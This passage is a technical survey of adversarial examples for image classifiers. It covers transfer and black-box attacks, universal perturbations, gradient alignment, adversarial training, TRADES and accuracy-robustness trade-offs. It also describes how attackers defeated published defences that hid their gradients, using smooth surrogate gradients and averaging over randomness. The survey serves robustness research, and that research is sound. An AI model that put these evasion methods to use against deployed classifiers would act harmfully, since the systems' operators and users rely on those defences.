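*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the measurement to ImageNet, using three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. The table gives the range of results over all pairs of different networks or, for attacks built from four source networks, over the five choices of target. For untargeted attacks and noise, the results are the share of photographs that the target misclassified, and for targeted attacks, the share that it assigned to the chosen class.

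| Perturbation | Root mean square change, in grey levels | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one source, small | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% to 16% |
| Untargeted, one source, large | about 23 | 61% to 95% |
| Gaussian noise | about 24 | 14% to 33% |
| Untargeted, four sources | about 17 | 94% to 100% |
| Targeted, one source | about 23 | 0% to 4% |
| Targeted, one source, larger | about 31 | 0% to 5% |
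| Targeted, four sources | about 30 | 11% to 46% |

As on MNIST in 2013, perturbations just large enough to fool the source model seldom fooled other models. Perturbations that transferred well were very large. A root mean square change of 23 grey levels is nearly six times what the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows, and random noise of that size caused some errors by itself. These transfer rates come from networks designed in 2014 and 2015. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) is a recent review and benchmark of transfer attacks.

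Targeted examples almost never made another network predict the chosen class, even when Liu and colleagues made the perturbation larger. To see why, they mapped each network's predictions around a photograph of an anemone fish, on a plane through the input space with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other in a random direction. The region that each network classified correctly had nearly the same outline in all five maps, so a step that made one network misclassify the image usually did the same to the others. Further out, the networks predicted different classes. No map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 classes, so a straight step along the gradient would rarely reach a class chosen in advance, even on the source network.

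The networks shared some mistakes. When examples made on VGG-16 fooled both networks in a pair, the two gave the same wrong answer 13% to 40% of the time, out of 999 possible wrong classes. A few common answers explain a little of this agreement. "Jigsaw puzzle" made up 7% to 15% of each network's wrong answers, but if two networks each gave that answer 12% of the time independently, they would agree on it only 1.4% of the time.

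### Several source models at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image which fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They averaged the class probabilities of four networks and searched for an image $x'$ to which the average gave a high probability of the chosen class $t$:

$$\text{minimize } -\log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\, p_i(t \mid x')\right).$$

They then tested the image on the fifth network, which had not been used in the search. It classified the image as the chosen class in 38% to 46% of cases when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. Untargeted examples made this way fooled the fifth network almost every time, with smaller perturbations than examples made from a single network had needed.

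A simple model shows how agreement among sources could help. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose that each network's gradient, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a part that all the networks share and a private part, and that the private parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part. If the shared part has squared length $c$, any two networks' gradients have a cosine of $c$. Averaging $k$ gradients leaves the shared part as it was but shrinks the private remainder, so the cosine between the average and the gradient of a new network is

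$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c + (1-c)/k}}.$$

With $c = 0.03$, the cosine is 0.03 for one source and about 0.057 for four. It cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.03}$, or about 0.17, however many sources the attacker adds. A perturbation that relies on one network's peculiarities does not fool the other three, so the search favours changes that work on all four.

Attacks succeeded more often when the target was a ResNet, probably because two of the four sources were also ResNets. Real networks may have some things in common only with networks of similar design.

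### One pattern for most images

In all these experiments, the attacker computed a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern $v$ that changes a network's answer on most images. For a classifier $f$, they required

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(f(x+v) \ne f(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

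where $\xi$ limits the size of the pattern and $\delta$ is the share of images on which it may fail. Their method goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't yet change the answer on an image, DeepFool finds the shortest addition that does, and the method adds it to the pattern and projects the result back to the allowed size.

The patterns computed from 10,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of ten grey levels per pixel value, changed the answers of six networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 other images. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, worked on more than 30% of new images. Retraining VGG-F on images with such patterns added reduced the success rate of a newly computed pattern only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and after a second round of retraining it was 80.0%.

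Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then added each network's pattern to the images given to the other five. Each column of the table is for the network they computed the pattern for, and each row is for the network they tested it on.

| Network tested | VGG-19 pattern | VGG-16 pattern | CaffeNet pattern | VGG-F pattern | ResNet-152 pattern | GoogLeNet pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.1% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 45.5% | 39.8% |
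| VGG-16 | 73.5% | 78.3% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 47.0% | 39.2% |
| CaffeNet | 57.2% | 55.8% | 93.3% | 71.8% | 46.3% | 43.8% |
| VGG-F | 64.0% | 63.4% | 74.0% | 93.7% | 46.3% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.0% | 63.4% | 48.0% | 47.4% | 84.0% | 45.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 53.6% | 56.5% | 47.7% | 48.4% | 50.5% | 78.9% |

The VGG-19 pattern changed the answers of each of the other networks on more than 53% of images. Transfer was strongest between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. These figures count every changed answer, including changes from one wrong class to another, so they can't be compared directly with the rates of Liu and colleagues.

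Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the orientation of the decision boundary near different images to explain why one pattern can work on so many of them. The shortest perturbation for an image meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction gives the boundary's orientation there. Their universal patterns had an L2 length of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale. If the orientations were unrelated from image to image, a universal pattern would have to be about as long as random noise that changes the answer, which has a length of about 20,000.

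"Universal adversarial perturbations" collected the shortest perturbations for many images on CaffeNet and found that a few directions accounted for much of the variation among them. Random vectors of length 2,000 drawn from the space spanned by the 100 most important directions changed the network's answer on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for unrestricted random vectors and 85% for the universal pattern. The decision boundaries around different images are therefore partly aligned, and the cross-model table suggests that different networks share some of these directions.

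### Counting the shared directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many independent directions lead to an adversarial example and how many of them two models share. In the linear approximation, a step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient $g$ raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. If misclassification requires a rise of only $\gamma$, the attacker can turn away from the gradient and still succeed, provided that the cosine between the step and the gradient is at least

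$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2}.$$

Tramèr and colleagues proved that at most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can meet this condition, rounded down and capped at the number of input values. The limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular directions cannot sum to more than 1. Arranging the directions evenly around the gradient reaches the limit. If the budget is five times as long as the attack needs, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and there are 25 such directions.

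On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 5, "The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" found an average of 44.28 perpendicular adversarial directions per image on a fully connected source network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper fully connected target. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time, so the adversarial examples filled a continuous region that the two networks largely shared. For two convolutional networks, the source had an average of 15.18 directions, of which only 2.24 transferred.

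The number of directions depends on the budget $\epsilon$ as well as on the network, and the formula implies that doubling $\epsilon$ quadruples the number. Tramèr and colleagues would have counted fewer directions with a budget smaller than 5, which is large for MNIST. It is about three times the average distance they measured from a digit to the decision boundary of one of their networks.

They also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. From each test digit they moved in a straight line until each of two models had changed its answer, and recorded how far apart the two changes were. They did this in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test digit of another class, and towards a random input that the model put in another class. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit in all three directions.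 In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was 1.64 from the digit on average, and another network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation slightly longer than the minimum needed to cross the first boundary would therefore usually cross both.

The support vector machine was an exception, because in adversarial directions computed for it, the other models' boundaries were much further from its own. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this came from how their implementation combined several two-class machines into one classifier. They also found that adversarial training widened the gap between two networks' boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63, which was still too small to stop perturbations of length 5 from transferring.

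### Data on which transfer fails

Because adversarial examples transferred between models so often, Tramèr and colleagues tested the hypothesis that whenever two models are both accurate and easy to fool, adversarial examples made on one will fool the other.

Tramèr and colleagues found a case where a form of the rule holds. The task was to tell 3s from 7s, and the perturbation, which can be computed without a model, moved each digit a distance of 4 along the line from the average image of its own class to the average of the other. It lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a quadratic classifier's from 99.3% to 51%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. A quadratic classifier can use products of pairs of pixel values as well as the values themselves. They proved that the perturbation makes a linear or quadratic classifier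 misclassify some digits if the classifier's weights point at least partly along the difference between the class averages. Every accurate linear and quadratic classifier they found for this task met that condition. The network results are measurements, and the convolutional network did not satisfy the conditions of the proof.

Then they altered the data so that the rule failed. They allowed negative pixel values and marked two pixels at the centre of each image. The two marked pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so their product identifies the class perfectly. A linear classifier can only use a weighted sum of the two pixels, which doesn't separate the classes because either pixel can be positive or negative in both. It learns the shape of the digit instead. The quadratic classifier can compute the product and relies on it.

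On the original digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between the linear and quadratic classifiers. On the altered digits, both models were still easy to fool, but ordinary gradient perturbations fooled only the linear model, and changing signs in the marked pixels fooled only the quadratic one.

This counterexample disproves the general rule by showing that two models can learn the same task from the same inputs and both be fragile without sharing adversarial examples. The transfer seen in experiments must therefore depend on the data and on what the models learn from them. The counterexample doesn't show that any natural data set behaves this way, and Tramèr and colleagues left that question open. An attacker who has a model of each kind can still fool both classifiers by adding the two perturbations together.

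### Gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for how much damage a transferred perturbation does. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the source model's loss at a clean image and $g$ the gradient of the target's. If both losses are close to linear near the image, the best L2 attack on the source is a step of length $\epsilon$ along $\hat g$. It raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta L = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

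where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with access to the target could raise its loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, so $\cos\theta$ is the fraction of the direct attack's effect that survives the transfer.

In an example with two input values, the target's gradient is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the source's is $(1, 0)$. With a budget of 0.5, a direct attack on the target moves the input by $(0.3, 0.4)$ and raises the loss by 2.5. The attack on the source moves it by $(0.5, 0)$ and raises the target's loss by 1.5. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.6, so the transferred perturbation would have to be 1.67 times as long to match the direct attack. If the source's gradient were $(4, -3)$, at right angles to the target's, the transferred perturbation would not change the target's loss. Doubling the source's gradient changes none of these numbers, but doubling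 the target's gradient doubles every rise in its loss.

Under an L-infinity budget, the attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. A transferred perturbation is therefore as harmful as a direct attack whenever the two models' gradients have the same sign at every pixel, even if their magnitudes differ.

A third factor, which doesn't appear in the formula, is how much the source model's loss surface changes when the model is retrained on different images from the same distribution. If it changes a lot, an attack may end at a peak that exists only on that one model. Demontis and colleagues therefore expected strongly regularized models, which have smoother losses, to make better sources.

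They tested this on MNIST 8s and 9s with support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and small neural networks, training sources and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits. For each kind of model, they compared a strongly and a weakly regularized version:

- The strongly regularized targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool.
- The strongly regularized sources produced examples that transferred better on average, including when the sources had only a fifth of their training data.
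- Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients had transferred attacks that came closer to the success of direct ones.

The results on Android malware were similar. Comparing gradient sizes is fair only between models of the same kind, because gradient size also depends on the scale of a model's scores.

The ImageNet measurements are compatible with this account, because the networks' gradients had a small but real component in common. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost at right angles, with average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04, and concluded that aligned gradients don't explain transfer on ImageNet. But these averages are larger than chance would produce. Unrelated directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in size, positive as often as negative, so the average over 100 images would be close to zero.

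That component may be enough for perturbations as large as theirs. With a cosine of 0.02, a transferred step must be 50 times as long as a direct one. The shortest perturbations that Carlini and Wagner found on another ImageNet network, Inception v3, had a root mean square change of about a sixth of a grey level, and 50 times that is about eight grey levels. When Liu and colleagues took single steps of about 23 grey levels along the source's gradient, the other networks misclassified 75% to 93% of the photographs. The estimate of eight grey levels is rough because it assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole step. For one photograph, they found that ResNet-152's answer switched between right and wrong several times as the image moved along VGG-16's gradient.

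The formula takes the alignment as given and doesn't explain why separately trained models have any. From 2019, researchers traced the alignment to fragile patterns in the data that many models learn to use.

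## 2017 to 2019: robust training and its cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training slightly improved clean accuracy on MNIST in 2014, and many researchers came to see it as a strong form of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training set. On that view, a robust network takes longer to train but should be at least as accurate as an ordinary one. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained larger networks against a stronger attack, and their robust CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than twice as many clean images as the same network with ordinary training.

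### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If an image's highest cross-entropy loss within the perturbation budget is below 0.69, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no such attack can succeed on that image.

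Nobody can solve either part exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between approximations. On CIFAR-10, one training step went like this:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network as it currently is, from a random start, with seven steps of 2 grey levels and a budget of 8.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
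4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, then discard the perturbed images.

The next batch needs new perturbations because the network has changed. Seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations to the one that ordinary training requires.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, where the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient at the maximizing point. Networks with ReLU units aren't smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

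Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points near each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network trained against PGD would resist any attack that uses only gradients. Their test could not rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss.

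The table compares the two kinds of training. Robust accuracy is against their strongest PGD attack.

| Data set | L-infinity budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The ordinary MNIST network classified only 6.4% of digits correctly after a single fast gradient sign step. Adversarial training made it far more robust and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the attack still succeeded on more than half of the images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison on another wide residual network and found a similar drop in clean accuracy, from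 95.29% to 85.49%.

Transferred examples did less damage than direct attacks. The robust CIFAR-10 network classified 86.0% of images correctly when the examples came from an ordinarily trained copy of the same network, almost as many as when the images were clean. Accuracy fell to 64.2% when the examples came from another adversarially trained copy.

### The role of network size

A fairly simple decision boundary can be enough to separate clean images. A robust network also has to keep the boundary outside a small cube around every image, which may require a much more complicated shape. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected robust training to need larger networks.

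"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested networks of different sizes. On MNIST, it started with a tiny convolutional network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. On CIFAR-10, it compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide. For a given attack, the loss on adversarial examples fell as the networks grew. Under PGD training, the smallest networks collapsed to giving the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task well from clean images. A network that is too small can therefore lose nearly all of its clean accuracy when it is trained for robustness.

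A larger network didn't make up for training on a weak attack. Networks trained on fast gradient sign examples at the full perturbation budgets overfit to that narrow set of perturbations, did badly on clean images, and had no robustness to PGD. With smaller budgets the loss is often close to linear, so the fast gradient sign method finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and is reasonable to train on.

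### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences published at the time seemed to offer more robustness, often without adversarial training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted by the ICLR conference that year. Each was claimed to be robust to an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a proof. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly.

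A defence can hide the gradient by inserting a step that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, except at the thresholds, where the code jumps. The attack uses the real encoding to compute the network's answer but replaces it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to an adversarial example.

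Other defences add randomness, for instance by resizing and padding the image differently each time. The gradient for one random choice may be a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many choices. One such defence randomly switches off units inside the network. Averaging ten gradients per step helped reduce its accuracy to zero.

A third group, which includes PixelDefend, first runs a long computation that moves the image towards one to which a generative model assigns high probability. The gradient can vanish or explode when backpropagated through so many operations. Since the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning left the image unchanged.

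The table gives the accuracy that the defences' designers had reported under attack, and the accuracy that remained under the new attacks.

| Defence | Data set | Reported | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
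| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

Defense-GAN was the one defence that failed only partly, keeping 55% accuracy on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues think even this accuracy came from imperfections in how it works, because a perfect version would have failed completely.

Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. A CIFAR-10 network that combined the two kept 30% accuracy under attack, while the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% with adversarial training alone. The encoding weakened the attack used during training, so the network was never trained on the stronger perturbations.

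Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradient:

- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many steps. The longer attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably become stuck.
- Examples transferred from another model do more harm than a direct attack. Transferred examples reduced the thermometer network with adversarial training to 67%, well below the 80% reported for the direct attack.
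- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't succeed on every image. With no limit, an attacker can replace the image with anything at all.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues warn that their list of checks for hidden gradients may not cover every case. Mądry and colleagues had already run all of these checks on their own defence, and it passed. It was one of two defences among the nine that did not hide gradients, both of which trained on adversarial examples. At a budget of 0.015, Mądry and colleagues' network had over 70% accuracy, while the other defence claimed about 15%.

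These failures affected what researchers could conclude about how much clean accuracy a model loses when it is made robust. A defence can hide the gradient without moving the decision boundary, so it can keep nearly all of its clean accuracy. Such defences had made it seem that models could become robust with little loss of accuracy.

### Accuracy and robustness among ordinary models

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet models that had not been trained to be robust. The models came from seven families, and their clean accuracy ranged from 56.9% (AlexNet) to 82.7% (NASNet). For each model, they drew test images from a common set of 1,000, left out those the model already misclassified, and searched for the smallest perturbation that made it choose a randomly chosen wrong class.

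The more accurate models tended to need smaller perturbations. Su and colleagues fitted a line to six of the models, using repeated gradient sign steps to measure the L-infinity distance:

$$\text{distance} \approx 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(\text{clean error rate}).$$

Each halving of the error rate lowers the distance by about 0.02. The line gives a distance of about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet, less than a third as much. It can't hold much beyond these models, because it reaches zero at a clean accuracy of about 88%, which would put the images on the decision boundary.

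The line is also less informative than it looks because the six models chosen were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model in the comparison was both more accurate and more robust. Robustness falls as accuracy rises along any such frontier by definition, so only the size of the fall is a finding.

Some of the other 12 models don't fit this trend. MobileNet-0.50, with a clean accuracy of 59.1%, was nearly as inaccurate as AlexNet but among the easiest to fool. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, the deeper versions were slightly more robust in the L-infinity norm and usually more accurate. Su and colleagues concluded that a network's design matters more to its robustness than its size. The results were similar when they used only the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly, so the trend doesn't come from testing the accurate models on harder pictures.

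Architecture also affected transfer. Across all 306 pairs of source and target models, adversarial examples made on the two VGG networks fooled every other model fairly often, while most examples made on the other networks transferred well only within the same family.

Unlike the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, this comparison doesn't measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and either result could hold without the other. Among the 18 models, accuracy changed together with the design, so the trend may come from features of newer designs rather than accuracy itself. Mądry and colleagues kept the design fixed and changed only the training, so the loss of clean accuracy in their experiment must come from the training.

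### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, studied when adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. They trained networks on increasing numbers of images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they used few images, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added images, and eventually the adversarially trained network became less accurate than the ordinary one. When they used all the training images, clean accuracy fell further as the training budget rose. The loss persisted when they mixed clean images into each batch, as Goodfellow's group had done in 2014.

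They then built a task in which the loss in clean accuracy is unavoidable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

Take $p = 0.95$, $d = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The sign of $x_1$ gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature does so only 54% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.032. A classifier that uses the sign of this average has a clean accuracy of

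$$\Phi\!\left(0.1\sqrt{1000}\right) = \Phi(3.16) \approx 99.9\%.$$

An attacker might now change every feature by up to 0.2, a fifth of the standard deviation of a weak feature. Shifting each weak feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class moves its mean from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, and the accuracy of the average falls to $\Phi(-3.16)$, or about 0.1%. A change of the same size can move $x_1$ only from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses $x_1$ alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

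Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. The classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy takes the sign of $2.94\,x_1 + 0.2\,(x_2 + \dots + x_{1001})$ and is right on 99.97% of clean inputs. The weak features typically contribute about 20 to this score, far more than $x_1$ can offset, so accuracy falls to 0.3% when the attacker shifts them.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every possible classifier for this task. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, and the attacker has an L-infinity budget of at least $2\eta$, then

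$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19. Robust accuracy is then at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, 76% when it is 96%, and 95% when it is 95%. The classifier that uses only $x_1$ achieves this last limit.

The bound follows from comparing attacked inputs labelled +1 with clean inputs labelled −1. The attacker shifts the weak features of the first group by $2\eta$, which gives them the same distribution as the weak features of the second group, so only $x_1$ still separates the groups. Given weak features from this distribution, let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when $x_1 = +1$, and $b$ the probability that it answers +1 when $x_1 = -1$. Its accuracy on the attacked inputs is $pa + (1-p)b$, and its error on the clean inputs is $(1-p)a + pb$. Since $p$ is at least one half, this accuracy is at most $p/(1-p)$ times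 this error. The same argument works with the labels exchanged, and averaging the two cases gives the theorem.

More training data can't help, because the bound holds even for a classifier that knows the whole distribution. But the theorem depends on strong assumptions about the data. The only robust feature must sometimes be wrong, and the attacker must be allowed to change the input enough to make every other feature look as though it came from the opposite class. With these assumptions, Tsipras and colleagues in effect chose a task for which no classifier is both very accurate and robust.

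People seem to be both accurate and robust when they look at photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. They argue that even if a perfect classifier exists, a network that depends on those patterns will lose accuracy when robust training stops it from using them.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the shift of $2\eta$ doesn't produce adversarial examples as the paper defines them. In the case with 1,000 weak features, even an observer who knew the exact distribution would assign nearly all of the shifted inputs to the other class, whereas people usually still assign an adversarial photograph to its original class. Researchers continued to dispute whether real images force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.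 *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour on real data when they trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it used only the well-correlated pixels. Each time they added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is the pattern expected from the constructed task, though a linear classifier for two digits is much simpler than a deep network for photographs.

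The evidence for deep networks was mostly visual. The loss gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise to a person, while the gradient of an adversarially trained network follows edges and other visible parts of the object. The two networks therefore seem to rely on different patterns in the image.

### TRADES: choosing the balance

If robustness costs accuracy, a designer may want to choose how much of one to give up for the other. Zhang and colleagues started from an exact identity. A classifier fails on an image under attack either because it already misclassifies the clean image or because the clean image, though correctly classified, lies within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. So

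$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error},$$

where natural error is the error on clean images and boundary error is the share of images that are correctly classified but within reach of the boundary. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had a clean accuracy of 87.30% and a robust accuracy of 47.04% in this comparison, the natural error was 12.7% and the boundary error about 40.3%. Most of its failures under attack were on images that it classified correctly when clean.

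Reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes every $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has a natural error of 0, but every input is within $\epsilon$ of a change of label, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is more robust because it has no boundary error, but its natural error is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

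Their training method, TRADES, minimizes a separate term for each error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is large when some permitted perturbation $x'$ greatly changes the network's probabilities. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes this term as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. A small weight $1/\lambda$ favours clean accuracy, and a very large one pushes the network towards giving every input the same answer.

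The method of Mądry and colleagues has no such control, since it trains the network to label the perturbed image correctly and doesn't use the clean image separately. The second term in TRADES doesn't involve the label, so it can also use unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues proved for the two-class case that a loss of this form is an upper bound on the excess robust error, and that no tighter bound of the same kind holds for every data distribution.

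A TRADES training step resembles a step of ordinary adversarial training. PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the network's probabilities most, and a parameter update then lowers the sum of both terms. The search has to start with a little random noise because the difference between the two predictions is at its minimum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights on the robustness term of the loss. The table shows results for seven of them, under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.031. The boundary error is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy under attack.

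| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by about 18 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only one. The boundary error still falls by about three points in that last step, but the rise in natural error cancels most of the benefit.

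On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16% over the whole range of weights, while robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in clean accuracy to MNIST being an easier task.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the training method. On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 had a clean accuracy of 88.64% and a robust accuracy of 49.14%, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. With a weight of 6, TRADES had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61%, which an attack with 1,000 steps lowered only to 56.43%. An older method that compared the predictions on a clean image and a randomly noisy copy kept 94.64% clean accuracy but had a robust accuracy of 0.15%. As in the earlier experiments on noise, training perturbations had to be adversarial to give much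 protection at this budget.

Adversarial training and TRADES were still the usual baselines when Wang, Ye and colleagues revisited the loss of clean accuracy in *Robust Alignment* (2026). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images that an attacker could push across the decision boundary with less than a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the training perturbations on these images hardly changed the network's robustness, and weakening them by a suitable amount improved its clean accuracy. Weakening them on the remaining images made the network much less robust. Standard adversarial training therefore seems to lose some clean accuracy without gaining any robustness in return.

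## 2018 to 2026: proofs about what is unavoidable

By 2018, attackers had broken most defences soon after publication, and theorists began to ask whether any defence could work. They investigated whether a classifier of high-dimensional inputs must have errors close to most of the inputs it gets right, and whether it can become robust only by giving up some accuracy on clean inputs. Researchers have proved versions of both claims, always under assumptions about the data or the model, and much of the later work tests whether real images meet those assumptions.

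### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task whose data distribution they knew exactly. Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A classifier with its boundary at a radius of 1.15 would be perfect and would tolerate every perturbation shorter than 0.15.

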